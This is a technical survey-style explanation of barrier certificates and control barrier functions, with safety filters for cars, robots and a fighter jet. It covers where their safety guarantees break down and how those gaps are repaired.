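The method of Wu and colleagues works directly from samples of the noise. It first computes a robust invariant set S from the dynamics and the range of the noise, without needing the noise distribution. It then fits a polynomial h that is at most zero outside the safe set. At each safe state outside S, h must grow by at least a fixed factor for every noise sample. Since h has a maximum over these states, it cannot keep growing, so the state must enter S within some number K of steps.

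A new disturbance might break this pattern. But if h has m coefficients and the number of independent samples is at least

(2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m)

then, with confidence 1 − δ, a new disturbance makes h grow as required with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the current state. The system then reaches S, and stays safe forever, with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. The sum-of-squares version adds one unknown to m. With ε = 0.03, δ = 0.001 and the 15 coefficients of a quartic in two variables, it needs 1,528 samples.

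The 99.9% is the confidence that the samples were not misleading, and (1 − ε)ᴷ is a lower bound on the probability of safety if they were not. In one example the safe set is a disc, and the noise can reach ±1 but is almost always close to zero. The largest robust invariant set fills only 10% of the disc, but the method certified 86.9% of the disc in a single run. The bound is 0.97 for states one step from S, 0.63 for states that may need 15 steps to reach S, and lower for states that may need more. Averaged over three runs, the bound was at least 0.8 on 42.8% of the disc and at least 0.5 on 74.2%. From the point (0.45, 0) the bound is 0.94 for all time, whereas an earlier method by the same group gives 0.97ᵀ for T steps, or about 0.05 after 100.

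Wu and colleagues assume that the designer knows the dynamics and the exact range of the noise, and that the samples come from the same distribution as the noise in operation. An error in the range is especially serious, because a disturbance outside the assumed range can push the state out of S. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) likewise distinguishes a wrong range, which affects the infinite-time guarantee, from a wrong distribution within the range, which affects the stated probability.

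## Control barrier functions and the safety filter

A barrier certificate verifies a closed-loop system whose controller is already fixed. If the search for a certificate fails, the designer has to change the controller and try again, without knowing which change would help. A control barrier function (CBF) instead determines which inputs keep the system safe at each state, so the controller can choose among them while the system runs.

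The theory assumes that the input enters the equations linearly:

x′ = f(x) + g(x)u

Many mechanical systems have this form, because forces and torques enter their equations linearly. By the chain rule,

h′ = p + q·u, where p = ∇h·f and q = ∇h·g

so any lower limit on h′ is a linear inequality in u. For the car and the function h = d − v²/(2a) from its viability kernel, p = −v and q = −v/a.

### From h′ ≥ 0 to h′ ≥ −α(h)

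Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer introduced the name "control barrier function" in 2007. According to the 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues, their condition in effect requires that some permitted input makes h′ ≥ 0. Control Lyapunov functions had already been defined by the existence of a suitable input, but for stability. The designer no longer needs to start with a controller, since any controller that picks inputs satisfying the condition will work.

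Requiring h′ ≥ 0 throughout the safe set has the same drawback as requiring B′ ≤ 0 for certificates. In the car example, h′ = −v(1 + u/a), so the car must brake fully whenever it is moving, even if the wall is a kilometre away.

In 2009 Keng Peng Tee, Shuzhi Sam Ge and Eng Hock Tay developed the barrier Lyapunov function, which is zero at a target and grows to infinity at the edge of the constraint set. For the robot in the corridor, −ln(1 − x²/25) is such a function. A controller that makes it decrease brings the robot to the middle and keeps it away from the ends, so one function ensures both stability and safety. But the robot still cannot move outwards, because that would make the function increase.

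Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada removed this restriction in 2014. They also used functions that grow to infinity at the boundary, such as 1/h, but allowed them to rise:

(1/h)′ ≤ γh, with γ > 0

Deep inside the set h is large, so 1/h may rise quickly. Near the boundary the permitted rate approaches zero. Since (1/h)′ = −h′/h², the condition is equivalent to h′ ≥ −γh³. Comparing h with the solution of w′ = −γw³ gives

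h(t) ≥ 1/√(2γt + 1/h(0)²)

which is positive at every time, so a state that starts inside never reaches the boundary.

This reciprocal form has two practical drawbacks. Its values grow without limit near the boundary, which is awkward for a computer on board a vehicle. It also gives no guidance if a gust pushes the state outside the set, where 1/h is negative. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, therefore added a version that uses h directly:

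h′ ≥ −α(h)

Here α is continuous and strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0, and is also defined for negative h. The function h is a CBF on a region D containing the safe set C if h is continuously differentiable and, at every state in D, some permitted input satisfies this inequality.

Aubin had already used the special case h′ ≥ −h in viability theory. Setting B = −h and α(h) = λh turns the CBF inequality into the exponential-type condition B′ ≤ −λB for barrier certificates. A certificate must satisfy this condition under a given controller, while a CBF only requires that some input satisfy it.

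In the corridor example, the limit on the robot's outward speed tightens near the boundary. With h = 25 − x² and α(h) = h, the robot's velocity u must satisfy −2xu ≥ −(25 − x²). At x = 1 the robot may move outwards at up to 12 m/s, at x = 4 at up to about 1.1 m/s, and at x = 5 not at all. Because the limit reaches zero only at the boundary, the robot can patrol the whole corridor.

### Why the condition guarantees safety

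The safety theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The functions f and g are locally Lipschitz.
- The function h is a CBF on D, and its gradient is nonzero wherever h = 0.
- The controller k is locally Lipschitz and, at every state in D, picks a permitted input with h′ ≥ −α(h).

The set C is then forward invariant for the closed-loop system.

This follows from Nagumo's theorem. On the boundary of C, h = 0, so α(h) = 0 and the condition gives h′ ≥ 0. The boundary is regular and the closed-loop system is locally Lipschitz, so the theorem implies that C is forward invariant.

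If D is open, it includes the states just outside C, and a second proof works without the assumption on the gradient, much like the proof for the condition B′ ≤ −λB. To leave C, a trajectory would need h to fall below zero. But α(h) is negative just outside C, so h must increase there, and the trajectory cannot leave.

As before, the guarantee lasts only as long as the trajectory exists.

Neither proof uses a restriction on h′ in the interior, and the theorem would hold without one. Restricting h′ there is still useful because it leads to smoother control. An older method called invariance control imposes conditions only at the boundary. Ames and colleagues point out in their 2016 paper that its control law is discontinuous and may chatter, meaning the input switches rapidly back and forth. With h′ ≥ −α(h), the limits on the input can tighten gradually as the state approaches the boundary.

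### States outside the set

Noise or a modelling error may push the state out of C. If the condition also holds outside C, h must rise there, driving the state back towards C. With α(h) = γh, the violation −h shrinks at least as fast as e^(−γt). For example, a robot at x = 5.1 has h = −1.01 and must move inwards at about 0.1 m/s or faster.

If C is compact and D is open, this makes C asymptotically stable, meaning that states that start close enough to C stay near it and approach it. The proof uses a Lyapunov function for C that is zero on C and −h outside it.

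The 2016 paper makes the same claim for unbounded sets if every trajectory exists for all time, but that condition is not sufficient. Let x₁′ = 1, x₂′ = 0 and h = −x₂·e^(−x₁), so that C is the half-plane x₂ ≤ 0. Then h′ = −h, which satisfies the barrier condition with α(h) = h. But a state that starts at x₂ = 1 stays one unit away from C forever, and h approaches zero only because the factor e^(−x₁) shrinks as x₁ grows.

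The car's function h = d − v²/(2a) is a CBF on the kernel but not on any larger region that includes moving cars with h < 0. For those cars, full braking only keeps h constant, and raising h would require braking harder than the limit a. A car that is already too close to stop will therefore hit the wall, whatever the choice of α. The safety theorem still applies inside the kernel, because the first proof requires only the condition on C and a regular boundary. The boundary is regular because the gradient of h, (1, −v/a), is never zero.

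### Is the condition too strict?

For compact sets, the CBF condition on the whole set is no stricter than Nagumo's condition on the boundary. Suppose that C is compact, that h is continuously differentiable with a nonzero gradient wherever h = 0, and that some controller makes C forward invariant, with a locally Lipschitz closed-loop system. Then h is a CBF on C.

The proof constructs α from the controller. For each r ≥ 0, let α₀(r) be the fastest rate at which h falls among the states in C where h ≤ r. Compactness guarantees this maximum exists. At r = 0 only the boundary remains, and Nagumo's theorem gives α₀(0) ≤ 0. As r grows, the maximum covers more states, so α₀ never decreases. Compactness also prevents α₀ from jumping above zero immediately after r = 0. There is therefore a continuous, strictly increasing function α with α(0) = 0 and α ≥ α₀, so h′ ≥ −α(h) holds throughout C.

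Without compactness the theorem can fail. Ames and colleagues give the example

x₁′ = −x₂/2

x₂′ = 1 − x₁³

with h = x₂ − x₁². A short calculation gives h′ = 1 + x₁h. On the boundary h′ is 1, so the set is invariant. But on the curve h = 1, the rate h′ = 1 + x₁ has no lower bound as x₁ goes to −∞. No value of α(1) is large enough.

The theorem guarantees only that some α works. For instance, x′ = 1 − x keeps the state between 0 and 1 if it starts there. The function h = x(1 − x) is nonnegative exactly on this interval, but it satisfies h′ ≥ −γh throughout the interval only if γ is at least 1. A designer who insisted on γ = 0.1 would wrongly conclude that h cannot be used to prove the system safe.

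### Changing the input as little as possible

Suppose a driver, or a controller built for speed or comfort, proposes the input k(x). A safety filter passes it on if it satisfies the CBF condition and otherwise replaces it with the closest input that does:

minimize |u − k(x)|² subject to p + q·u ≥ −α(h)

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints. With one constraint and no limits on the input, it has a simple solution. Let

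s = −(p + q·k(x) + α(h))

be the amount by which the proposed input misses the condition. If s ≤ 0, the proposal is acceptable. If s > 0, the filter must add a change e with q·e ≥ s. Since q·e is at most |q| times |e|, the change has length at least s/|q|, and only a change in the direction of q can be that short. The filter's output is therefore

u = k(x) + max{0, s}·q/|q|²

Randy Freeman and Petar Kokotović had used the same idea with control Lyapunov functions in the 1990s to find the smallest input that stabilizes a system.

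If f, g, k, α and the gradient of h are locally Lipschitz, and q is never zero, the filtered controller is locally Lipschitz too, as the safety theorem requires. Where q = 0, the input has no immediate effect on h, but the definition of a CBF guarantees p ≥ −α(h), so no correction is needed.

Limits on the input add further linear constraints. The problem remains a quadratic program, but the formula above may return an input outside the limits, so a computer has to solve the program at each step. Ames and colleagues note that their proof of Lipschitz continuity does not cover this case. The program may have no solution if h was chosen without considering the input limits.

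### The filter in the car

For the car, the condition −v(1 + u/a) ≥ −α(h) becomes

u ≤ a(α(h)/v − 1)

In the kernel, α(h) is never negative, so this limit is never below −a and the filter never commands more braking than the brakes can deliver.

When the car is 60 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, with a = 5 m/s², it needs 40 m to stop, so h = 20. The condition is −20 − 4u ≥ −α(20). The table gives the limit on u for three choices of α, and the gap at which the filter would start to brake for a driver who coasts at 20 m/s.

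| α(h) | Limit on u at 60 m | Gap at which braking starts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5h | −2.5 m/s² | 80 m |
| h | 0 | 60 m |
| 2h | 5 m/s² | 50 m |

At 60 m, with α(h) = 0.5h, the filter brakes a coasting driver's car at 2.5 m/s². With α(h) = h, it lets the driver coast but not accelerate. With α(h) = 2h, it intervenes only if the driver tries to accelerate at more than 5 m/s².

All three filters protect the same set of states and differ only in how early they intervene. As α becomes steeper, the gap at which braking starts approaches 40 m, and the filter behaves more like the driver who coasts to the edge of the kernel and then brakes fully.

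If the driver keeps coasting from 60 m with α(h) = h, the filter gradually increases the braking to about 3.0 m/s² after one second and 4.1 m/s² after two. While the filter is active, h = 20e^(−t), so the car approaches the wall more and more slowly without touching it.

The filter also helps the gentle driver, who would otherwise hit the wall from 60 m. At 20 m/s this driver proposes −4 m/s², which all three filters accept. As the car slows and the driver eases off, the filter eventually adds enough braking to keep the car from hitting the wall.

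### Cruise control with a safety constraint

A filter needs someone else to propose an input. The quadratic program can also take over this task if a control Lyapunov function V describes the goal. Its unknowns are then the input u and a number δ:

minimize u² + c·δ² subject to V′ ≤ −γ(V) + δ and h′ ≥ −α(h)

The number δ allows V to fall more slowly than γ(V), or even to rise, with a penalty set by the weight c. The safety condition has no such allowance, so if the goal and the constraint conflict, the controller gives up progress towards the goal. An earlier method merged the two functions into one control law and worked only if both conditions could be satisfied at once.

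Ames and colleagues tested this approach in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed but slows down behind other cars. The controlled car starts at 18 m/s, 150 m behind a car moving at 10 m/s, and its target speed is 22 m/s. The goal function is V = (v − 22)². For safety, the gap D in metres must be at least 1.8 times the speed v in metres per second, so

h = D − 1.8v

This corresponds to the "half the speedometer" rule of thumb, which gives a following distance of 40 m at 80 km/h. The controller minimizes the squared acceleration plus the penalty on δ and enforces the constraint with the reciprocal barrier function −ln(h/(1 + h)).

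The car reached its target speed while the road ahead was clear enough, then slowed to match the car in front, and h stayed positive throughout. But the car accelerated and braked harder than typical comfort limits allow, because the program did not limit the force on the wheels.

Simply adding a force limit could leave the program without a solution. Suppose the car is driving at 22 m/s, at the minimum gap of 39.6 m behind a car moving at a steady 10 m/s. Ignoring air resistance, h′ = 10 − 22 − 1.8u. To keep h from falling, the car must brake at 6.7 m/s² or more, but if its brakes are limited to 5 m/s², it can't. The controller therefore needs a controlled invariant set inside the constraint set h ≥ 0.

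Ames and colleagues therefore derived two new functions from braking distances, similar to d − v²/(2a). Both ensure that the permitted braking is always enough to maintain the required gap. One describes the largest possible safe set if rolling resistance is negligible, while the other is simpler but more cautious.

They treat lane keeping in the same way. A typical car in a US lane can be at most about 0.9 m off centre. If it is y metres to one side and drifting further out at speed y′, they use

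h = 0.9 − y − y′²/(2a)

where a is now the largest permitted sideways acceleration. This is the car at the wall again, with the edge of the lane as the wall.

Computers can solve such small programs quickly. The 2016 paper reports that quadratic programs for stabilization ran 200 to 1,000 times per second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars. In the 2019 survey, Ames and colleagues demonstrate speed control and lane keeping with CBFs on small wheeled robots, one of which follows another along a lane.

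The survey's simulation of the two-legged robot DURUS shows how to turn a requirement at the end of a step into one that holds throughout it. The robot walks on stepping stones, so its foot must land within a short stretch of ground. The designers draw two circles and require the foot to stay inside one and outside the other. The region between the circles meets the ground only at the stone. A CBF for each circle, based on the foot's distance from the centre, keeps the foot in that region. Because the motors affect these distances only through their second derivatives, the controller needs an extended form of the CBF condition.

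### Guardrails on a fighter jet

In September 2024, test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California tried to break the safety limits of a modified F-16, and a system called Guardrails adjusted their commands to prevent this. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* that, to their knowledge, this was the first use of a CBF-based controller on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

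Guardrails obtains its safe set from a backup manoeuvre, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. From the current state, the computer predicts the next T seconds of this manoeuvre. The state is safe if the aircraft would stay within all limits during those T seconds and end in a set it would never leave under the same manoeuvre. The function h is the minimum of the safety margins along the predicted path and the margin for ending in that set. For the car, with full braking as the backup and a long enough prediction, this gives the familiar d − v²/(2a).

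A quadratic program would need the gradient of this h, which is expensive to compute for an aircraft model with eight state variables. Guardrails instead blends the two commands:

u = (1 − λ)·(pilot's command) + λ·(backup command), with λ = e^(−βh)

The number β > 0 sets how quickly the backup takes over as the aircraft nears the boundary of the safe set. Far inside the set, λ is close to zero and the aircraft follows the pilot's command almost exactly. At the boundary, λ is 1 and the aircraft follows the backup manoeuvre, which keeps it in the set. By Nagumo's theorem, invariance depends only on what happens at the boundary, so the aircraft stays in the set whatever the pilot commands.

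The blend sometimes changes the driver's input more than necessary. For the car at 60 m, with h = 20 and β = 0.05, λ is about 0.37. A coasting driver gets 1.8 m/s² of braking, and a driver who brakes at 4 m/s² gets 4.4. The three filters in the table would leave the second driver's input unchanged.

The tests covered 14 scenarios over five flights. In one, the altitude had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and later to descend through the floor. The aircraft stayed within the limits, and λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. In another, the pilot flew at the edge of a forbidden zone and repeatedly tried to turn into it. Guardrails held the aircraft parallel to the edge.

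Singletary and colleagues report that Guardrails completed all the tests successfully, but the measured load on the aircraft went outside its limits of 0.2 and 4 g by fractions of a g. Guardrails enforced these limits by capping the commanded load, without using a barrier function. In the model, the load follows the command without overshooting, but the aircraft's real actuators behave in a more complicated way. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the altitude limit, and Guardrails began to intervene relatively far from the floor.

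The safety proof applies to a simplified model in which the aircraft is a point mass and there is no wind. The flights are therefore evidence that the method tolerates some modelling error, though 14 scenarios are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

### Filters as feedback

For linear models, engineers can often avoid solving an optimization problem in flight. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) derives an explicit filter that needs only two saturation operations and fixed matrix calculations. In a simulation of a nonlinear aircraft model, the filter used two control inputs to keep roll rate, sideslip angle and sideways acceleration within their limits. Sideways acceleration peaked at 0.00771 g with this filter, but reached 0.00975 g, above its limit, with a simpler filter that handled only roll rate and sideslip.

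Eugene Lavretsky, a Boeing engineer and one of the translators of Nagumo's paper, also favours explicit formulas. But Lavretsky (2026), in *Control of Flight*, objects to calling such a module a filter and does not consider it safe in itself. Its output depends on the measured state, so it adds a feedback loop to the aircraft. Near a limit, it largely cancels the original controller, so the stability that engineers established for that controller no longer applies.

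A system can respect its limits and still become unstable. Let

x₁′ = u

x₂′ = x₁ + x₂

A safety filter can enforce its constraint and still destabilize the system. For the system x₁′ = u, x₂′ = x₁ + x₂, the controller u = −4x₁ − 6x₂ brings both variables to zero. But if a filter keeps x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ starts at 2, then x₂′ is always at least 1, so x₂ grows without limit.

Lavretsky gives a test for this problem in linear systems. The test depends on the system, the limited outputs and the CBF's parameters, but not on the original controller. He also gives explicit formulas for stability margins, which measure how much the strength or delay of the feedback can change before the system becomes unstable. Engineers already use these margins to assess ordinary flight controllers.

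## Where the control barrier guarantee breaks, and the repairs

The safety theorem for CBFs applies only if the input affects h′, every state has a permitted input that satisfies the CBF condition, and either the boundary is regular or the condition also holds outside the safe set. It also assumes an exact model, exact measurements and a controller that updates its input continuously. Real systems often violate at least one of these assumptions.

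### When the input does not appear in h′

For the car at the wall, the obvious choice h = d gives h′ = −v. This does not contain u, so a filter cannot change h′ by adjusting u. The input appears only in the second derivative, h″ = −u, which means that h has relative degree two. Limits on position usually have relative degree two when the input is a force or an acceleration.

The standard repair turns the CBF condition itself into a second constraint. Let

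ψ = h′ + α₁(h)

While ψ ≥ 0, h′ is at least −α₁(h), so h cannot become negative. Since ψ′ contains u, the controller can keep ψ from becoming negative by enforcing

ψ′ ≥ −α₂(ψ)

The invariant set consists of the states where both h and ψ are at least zero. If the input first appears in a higher derivative, one repeats the step.

Quan Nguyen and Koushil Sreenath introduced a version with linear functions in 2016, under the name exponential CBFs. With α₁(h) = k₁h and α₂(ψ) = k₂ψ, the condition becomes

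h″ + (k₁ + k₂)h′ + k₁k₂h ≥ 0

If equality holds, h decays at the rates k₁ and k₂, so engineers can choose the gains with standard methods from linear control. Ames and colleagues explain that both gains must be real and positive, and that k₁ must be at least −h′/h at the start. For a car 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s, this means k₁ ≥ 1/3. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) generalized the construction to nonlinear α₁ and α₂.

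For the car, the condition is

u ≤ k₁k₂d − (k₁ + k₂)v

and the invariant set is d ≥ v/k₁. With k₁ = 0.2, this is the gentle driver's set, d ≥ 5v. On its edge the condition requires u ≤ −0.2v, which is exactly how the gentle driver brakes.

The construction can fail if the effect of the input vanishes at some states. Suppose the robot in the corridor now chooses its acceleration u, and let y be its velocity. With h = 25 − x²,

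h″ = −2y² − 2xu

In the middle of the corridor x is zero, so u has no effect on h″. The condition there reduces to 2y² ≤ α₂(α₁(25)), which fails at high enough speeds whatever α₁ and α₂ are. With both gains equal to 1, the limit is about 3.5 m/s. A faster robot violates the condition even if its brakes could stop it before the wall. Using two functions, 5 − x and 5 + x, avoids the problem because u always affects their second derivatives. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives a similar example in which no choice of α₁ and α₂ works. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) allows the effect of the input to vanish at some states but still requires the condition to hold there.

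### When the inputs are too weak

With k₁ = 0.4 and k₂ = 0.5, a car 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s is inside the set d ≥ 2.5v. The condition requires

u ≤ 0.2 × 60 − 0.9 × 20 = −6 m/s²

The brakes can deliver only 5 m/s², so the quadratic program has no solution. Yet constant braking at 3.3 m/s² would stop the car in time.

With k₂ raised to 1, the condition requires this car to brake at only 4 m/s² at first, and the braking peaks at about 4.8 m/s². Raising k₂ does not help a car at 50 m, on the edge of the set, because ψ = 0 there and the condition requires braking at 0.4v = 8 m/s² whatever α₂ is.

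Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026), in *On the Degree of Safety*, distinguish two causes of such failures. In intrinsic infeasibility, the set is not controlled invariant under the available inputs, so no choice of h and α for that set can help. In representational infeasibility, the set is controlled invariant, but the chosen h and α impose a condition that no available input can satisfy at some states. One of their examples is x′ = x(1 − x²) + xu with |u| ≤ 1/4 and the safe set |x| ≤ 1. The function h = 1 − x² works with α(h) = h/2 but fails with α(h) = h/4.

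They also measure how much control a set requires, as a multiple of what is available. For the set d ≥ 2.5v and speeds up to 20 m/s, this ratio is 8/5 = 1.6, so the designer must fit brakes that are 60% stronger or choose a different set. With k₁ = 0.25 the ratio falls to 1, but the car must stay at least 80 m away at 20 m/s, which is twice its braking distance.

In a simulation of a vehicle approaching a boundary, Lin and colleagues raised the gains from 4 to 8 when the program no longer had a solution. This restored a solution only briefly, and the vehicle crossed the boundary. Even maximum braking from the start would not have prevented the crossing. The repair, as for the car, was to replace the constraint on position with one that keeps the vehicle in states from which it can stop in time.

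For more complicated systems, engineers need a way to construct such a set. One option, used in Guardrails, is to choose a backup manoeuvre and define h as the smallest safety margin along its whole predicted path. Following the manoeuvre cannot lower this minimum, because it already accounts for the rest of the path. The backup input therefore always satisfies the CBF condition.

Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) prove in *Backup Control Barrier Functions* that such an h has relative degree one under mild assumptions. They report that a good backup manoeuvre gives a set close to the largest possible one in many practical problems. A poor one makes the set smaller than necessary. For example, if the car's backup brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 5 m/s², then h = d − v²/6, and at 20 m/s the car must stay 67 m away instead of 40 m.

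The computer must simulate the manoeuvre at every update and calculate how the predicted path depends on the current state. With n state variables, this second calculation usually adds n² equations to the simulation, or 64 for the aircraft model's eight variables. *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints* (2023) notes that the invariant set in which a prediction of limited length must end may be small. It also replaces the minimum over the path with a smooth approximation, because the exact minimum can have kinks.

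In *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems*, Mesbah, Pourtakdoust and colleagues (2024) predict the trajectory only until h stops falling. They add the predicted change in h to its current value and call the result h_P. This method needs no invariant set at the end of the prediction. For h = d and full braking, h_P is again d − v²/(2a).

However, their formula for the rate of change of h_P leaves out how the applied input shifts the predicted path. For example, suppose the cruise-control function is h = d − 1.8v behind a stationary car, and the prediction assumes full braking at 5 m/s². If the driver coasts at a constant 20 m/s, the gap shrinks by 20 m per second, so h_P falls by 20 per second. Their formula gives a fall of only 9 per second. A filter that uses it can therefore let h_P fall much faster than α permits. Computing the correct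 rate requires the gradient of the prediction, which the method was meant to avoid calculating.

The value function V from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability gives the largest possible set. Wherever V has a gradient, some permitted input keeps V from falling, so V satisfies the CBF condition for every α. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) builds barriers from value functions this way. The drawback is that computing V requires a grid.

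### When no continuous controller exists

The theorem also requires a locally Lipschitz controller, which may not exist even if every state has a permitted input. *Viscosity CBFs* (2025) gives an example in which u can only be −1 or 1. Inside the unit disc the system follows x₁′ = 0, x₂′ = u, and h = 1 − x₁² − x₂². The better of the two inputs gives h′ = 2|x₂|, which is never negative, so the CBF condition holds. But at (1, 0) both inputs move the state out of the disc. A controller would have to switch between −1 and 1 as x₂ changes sign, so it cannot be continuous. If u could take any value between −1 and 1, the controller u = −x₂ would keep the state in the disc.

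Ghanbarpour and colleagues prove that a continuous safe controller exists if, among other conditions, the permitted inputs form a closed convex set and some input makes B strictly decrease at the boundary and just outside it. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, warns that a quadratic program's output can still jump in practice when different constraints become active or when the solver's tolerances matter.

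### When constraints conflict

The union of controlled invariant sets is controlled invariant, but their intersection may not be. Suppose the car is 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and a truck follows 5 m behind at the same speed. The truck can brake at only 2 m/s², so it needs 100 m to stop. The car can stop before the wall, and it could stay ahead of the truck on an open road, but it cannot do both here.

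Some pairs of constraints are harmless. Mesbah and colleagues consider two functions whose gradients point in opposite directions at every state, such as those for an upper and a lower limit on the same quantity. When one function falls, the other rises, so only one restricts the input at a time.

For other combinations, the designer can define h as the smallest of all the safety margins along a single backup manoeuvre. Since that manoeuvre respects every constraint, its input satisfies them all at once. For the car and the truck, the resulting set correctly excludes the state above. The designer can also let the program violate one constraint at a penalty, but that constraint then loses its guarantee.

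Kim tested a filter on a simulated robot moving among 20 moving obstacles. A policy trained by reinforcement learning proposed the robot's velocity, and the filter updated it every 0.1 seconds. Over 500 runs, the filter reduced the collision rate from 19.4% to 10.8%. Kim attributes the remaining collisions to conflicts between constraints under limited inputs and to the time between updates, but did not measure how much each contributed. Moving obstacles also change h even when the robot stands still, so a guarantee needs a limit on their speed.

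### When the model or the measurements are wrong

Suppose a disturbance w adds to the velocity of the state, with |w| ≤ m. It can lower h′ by at most m·|∇h|, so the robust condition adds this amount as a margin:

p + q·u ≥ −α(h) + m·|∇h|

A robot chooses its velocity u and must stay left of a wall at x = 5. With h = 5 − x and α(h) = 5h, the ordinary filter allows u ≤ 5(5 − x). If gusts can push the robot at up to 0.5 m/s, the robust filter allows only u ≤ 5(5 − x) − 0.5. With this filter, the robot stops 10 cm from the wall in still air.

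Input-to-state safety instead accepts a limited violation. If the controller enforces the ordinary condition with α(h) = γh, inside and outside the set, and |∇h| is at most G, then

h′ ≥ −γh − mG

The right-hand side is zero at h = −mG/γ, so h never falls below this value if the state starts in the safe set. In the example, the gusts can push the robot at most 10 cm past the line, so the designer could move the line 10 cm inwards to compensate. A larger γ reduces the violation but requires a stronger response.

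Both approaches work only if the actuators can deliver the extra effort. If a slope or a tailwind can add 0.5 m/s² to the car's acceleration, full braking decelerates it at only 4.5 m/s² in the worst case. The safe set must then shrink to d ≥ v²/9, which requires about 44 m at 20 m/s instead of 40 m. *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints* (2026) addresses this combination of disturbances and limited inputs.

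Measurement errors need a similar margin, since the input must be safe for every state consistent with the measurement. If the sensors can overstate the gap by up to 1 m and understate the speed by up to 0.5 m/s, a car with a measured speed of 20 m/s needs a measured gap of at least 43 m. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the backup method to errors in the estimated state.

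If the unknown quantity is a constant, such as the car's mass, the controller can estimate it while driving. *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (Panja, 2024) describes adaptive CBFs, which let the safe set depend on the estimate. Engineers can also learn a model of the error from data to reduce the margin.

Lin and colleagues prove that the value of h does not show how much error a state can tolerate, so a state with h = 20 is not necessarily safer than one with h = 10. Multiplying a CBF by a positive function that equals 1 near the boundary gives another CBF for the same set, with a suitably adjusted α. One can choose the new CBF's value and gradient freely at any finite number of interior states.

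### Between updates

A digital controller computes an input, holds it for a short time Δ and then computes the next one. The CBF condition may hold at each update but fail in between. The car's filter, with h = d − v²/(2a) and α(h) = 2h, lets the driver accelerate at 5 m/s² when the car is 60 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s. If the filter updates once per second, by the next update the car is 37.5 m from the wall at 25 m/s and needs 62.5 m to stop. With ten updates per second, h falls only from 20 to about 16 in the first step, and the filter can still correct the input in time.

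To correct for the delay, let c = h′ + α(h), which must stay at or above zero. If c can fall by at most L per second while the input is constant, it is enough to require

c ≥ LΔ

at each update. Then c cannot become negative before the next one.

Suppose the robot near the wall has a top speed of 2 m/s, α(h) = 20h and ten updates per second. At 0.1 m from the wall, the uncorrected filter lets it move at 2 m/s, so by the next update it is 0.1 m past the wall. The quantity c = 20h − u falls by at most 40 per second, or 4 between updates, so the margin is 4. The corrected filter allows u ≤ 20h − 4 and stops the robot 0.2 m from the wall, which is the distance it can cover between updates at top speed.

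This correction is sufficient but can be too cautious. With α(h) = 5h, the robot covers at most half the remaining distance in each interval, so it never hits the wall even without a margin. Faster updates reduce the margin in proportion to the interval Δ.

### When the boundary is not regular

The earlier example x′ = 1 with h = −x³ passes the boundary test only because the gradient of h is zero there. Konda and colleagues call h a minimal barrier function if it satisfies the comparison condition h′ ≥ −μ(h) on the whole domain, which does not require a regular boundary. Only the values of μ at zero and just below it determine whether solutions of w′ = −μ(w) can fall below zero.

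If μ(0) = 0 and μ is at most zero just below zero, w cannot fall below zero. If μ is positive there, the time w takes to fall from 0 to −ε is the integral of 1/μ from −ε to 0, so μ is suitable if this integral is infinite. For μ(w) = 5|w| it is infinite, so h passes the test. For h = −x³ and x′ = 1, μ must be at least 3|w|^(2/3) just below zero. The integral is then finite, at most ε^(1/3), so h correctly fails the test. Konda and colleagues also allow μ(0) < 0 and functions that change sign infinitely often just below zero. Together these cases cover every suitable continuous μ.

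The method can certify sets that have no regular boundary, such as the unit circle. Let the distance r from the origin follow r′ = r(1 − r²), and let h = −(r² − 1)². Then

h′ = 4r²(r² − 1)²

which is never negative, so μ = 0 works and the circle is invariant.

It also helps when the car is outside its kernel, where full braking can only keep h = d − v²/(2a) constant. This violates h′ ≥ −α(h) but satisfies the weaker condition with μ(h) = 0 for negative h. However, the weaker condition does not ensure that a state outside the set returns to it.

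### Functions that are not control barrier functions

Finding a function that meets all these conditions is difficult, and many robotics papers simply choose an h that describes the obstacles and call it a CBF. Kim argues this can make the safety claim circular. The theorem guarantees safety if a suitable input always exists, and these papers assume that one does. Kim calls such an h a candidate until someone has verified this condition under the real input limits.

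Kim measured the consequences by simulating a robot with a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s² among ten fixed obstacles. The filter used the higher-order condition with gains k₁ = k₂. The table gives the share of 100 trials that ended in a collision.

| Gains | Top speed 1 m/s | Top speed 3 m/s | Top speed 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 4 | 17% | 68% | 60% |
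| 5 | 50% | 82% | 74% |

The same candidate's collision rate ranged from 0% to 82%, depending on the gains and the top speed. Kim points out that even a rate of 0% in these trials does not prove safety. A system that collides in 3% of trials still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision.

A cruder filter that checked only the predicted position two steps ahead led to collisions in 87% to 93% of trials. When Kim let the robot choose its velocity directly, neither filter led to any collisions, and the same was true of a simulated robot arm. Such systems can stop instantly, so they stay safe among fixed obstacles whenever the controller commands zero velocity. Success on such a system is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on cars or aircraft.

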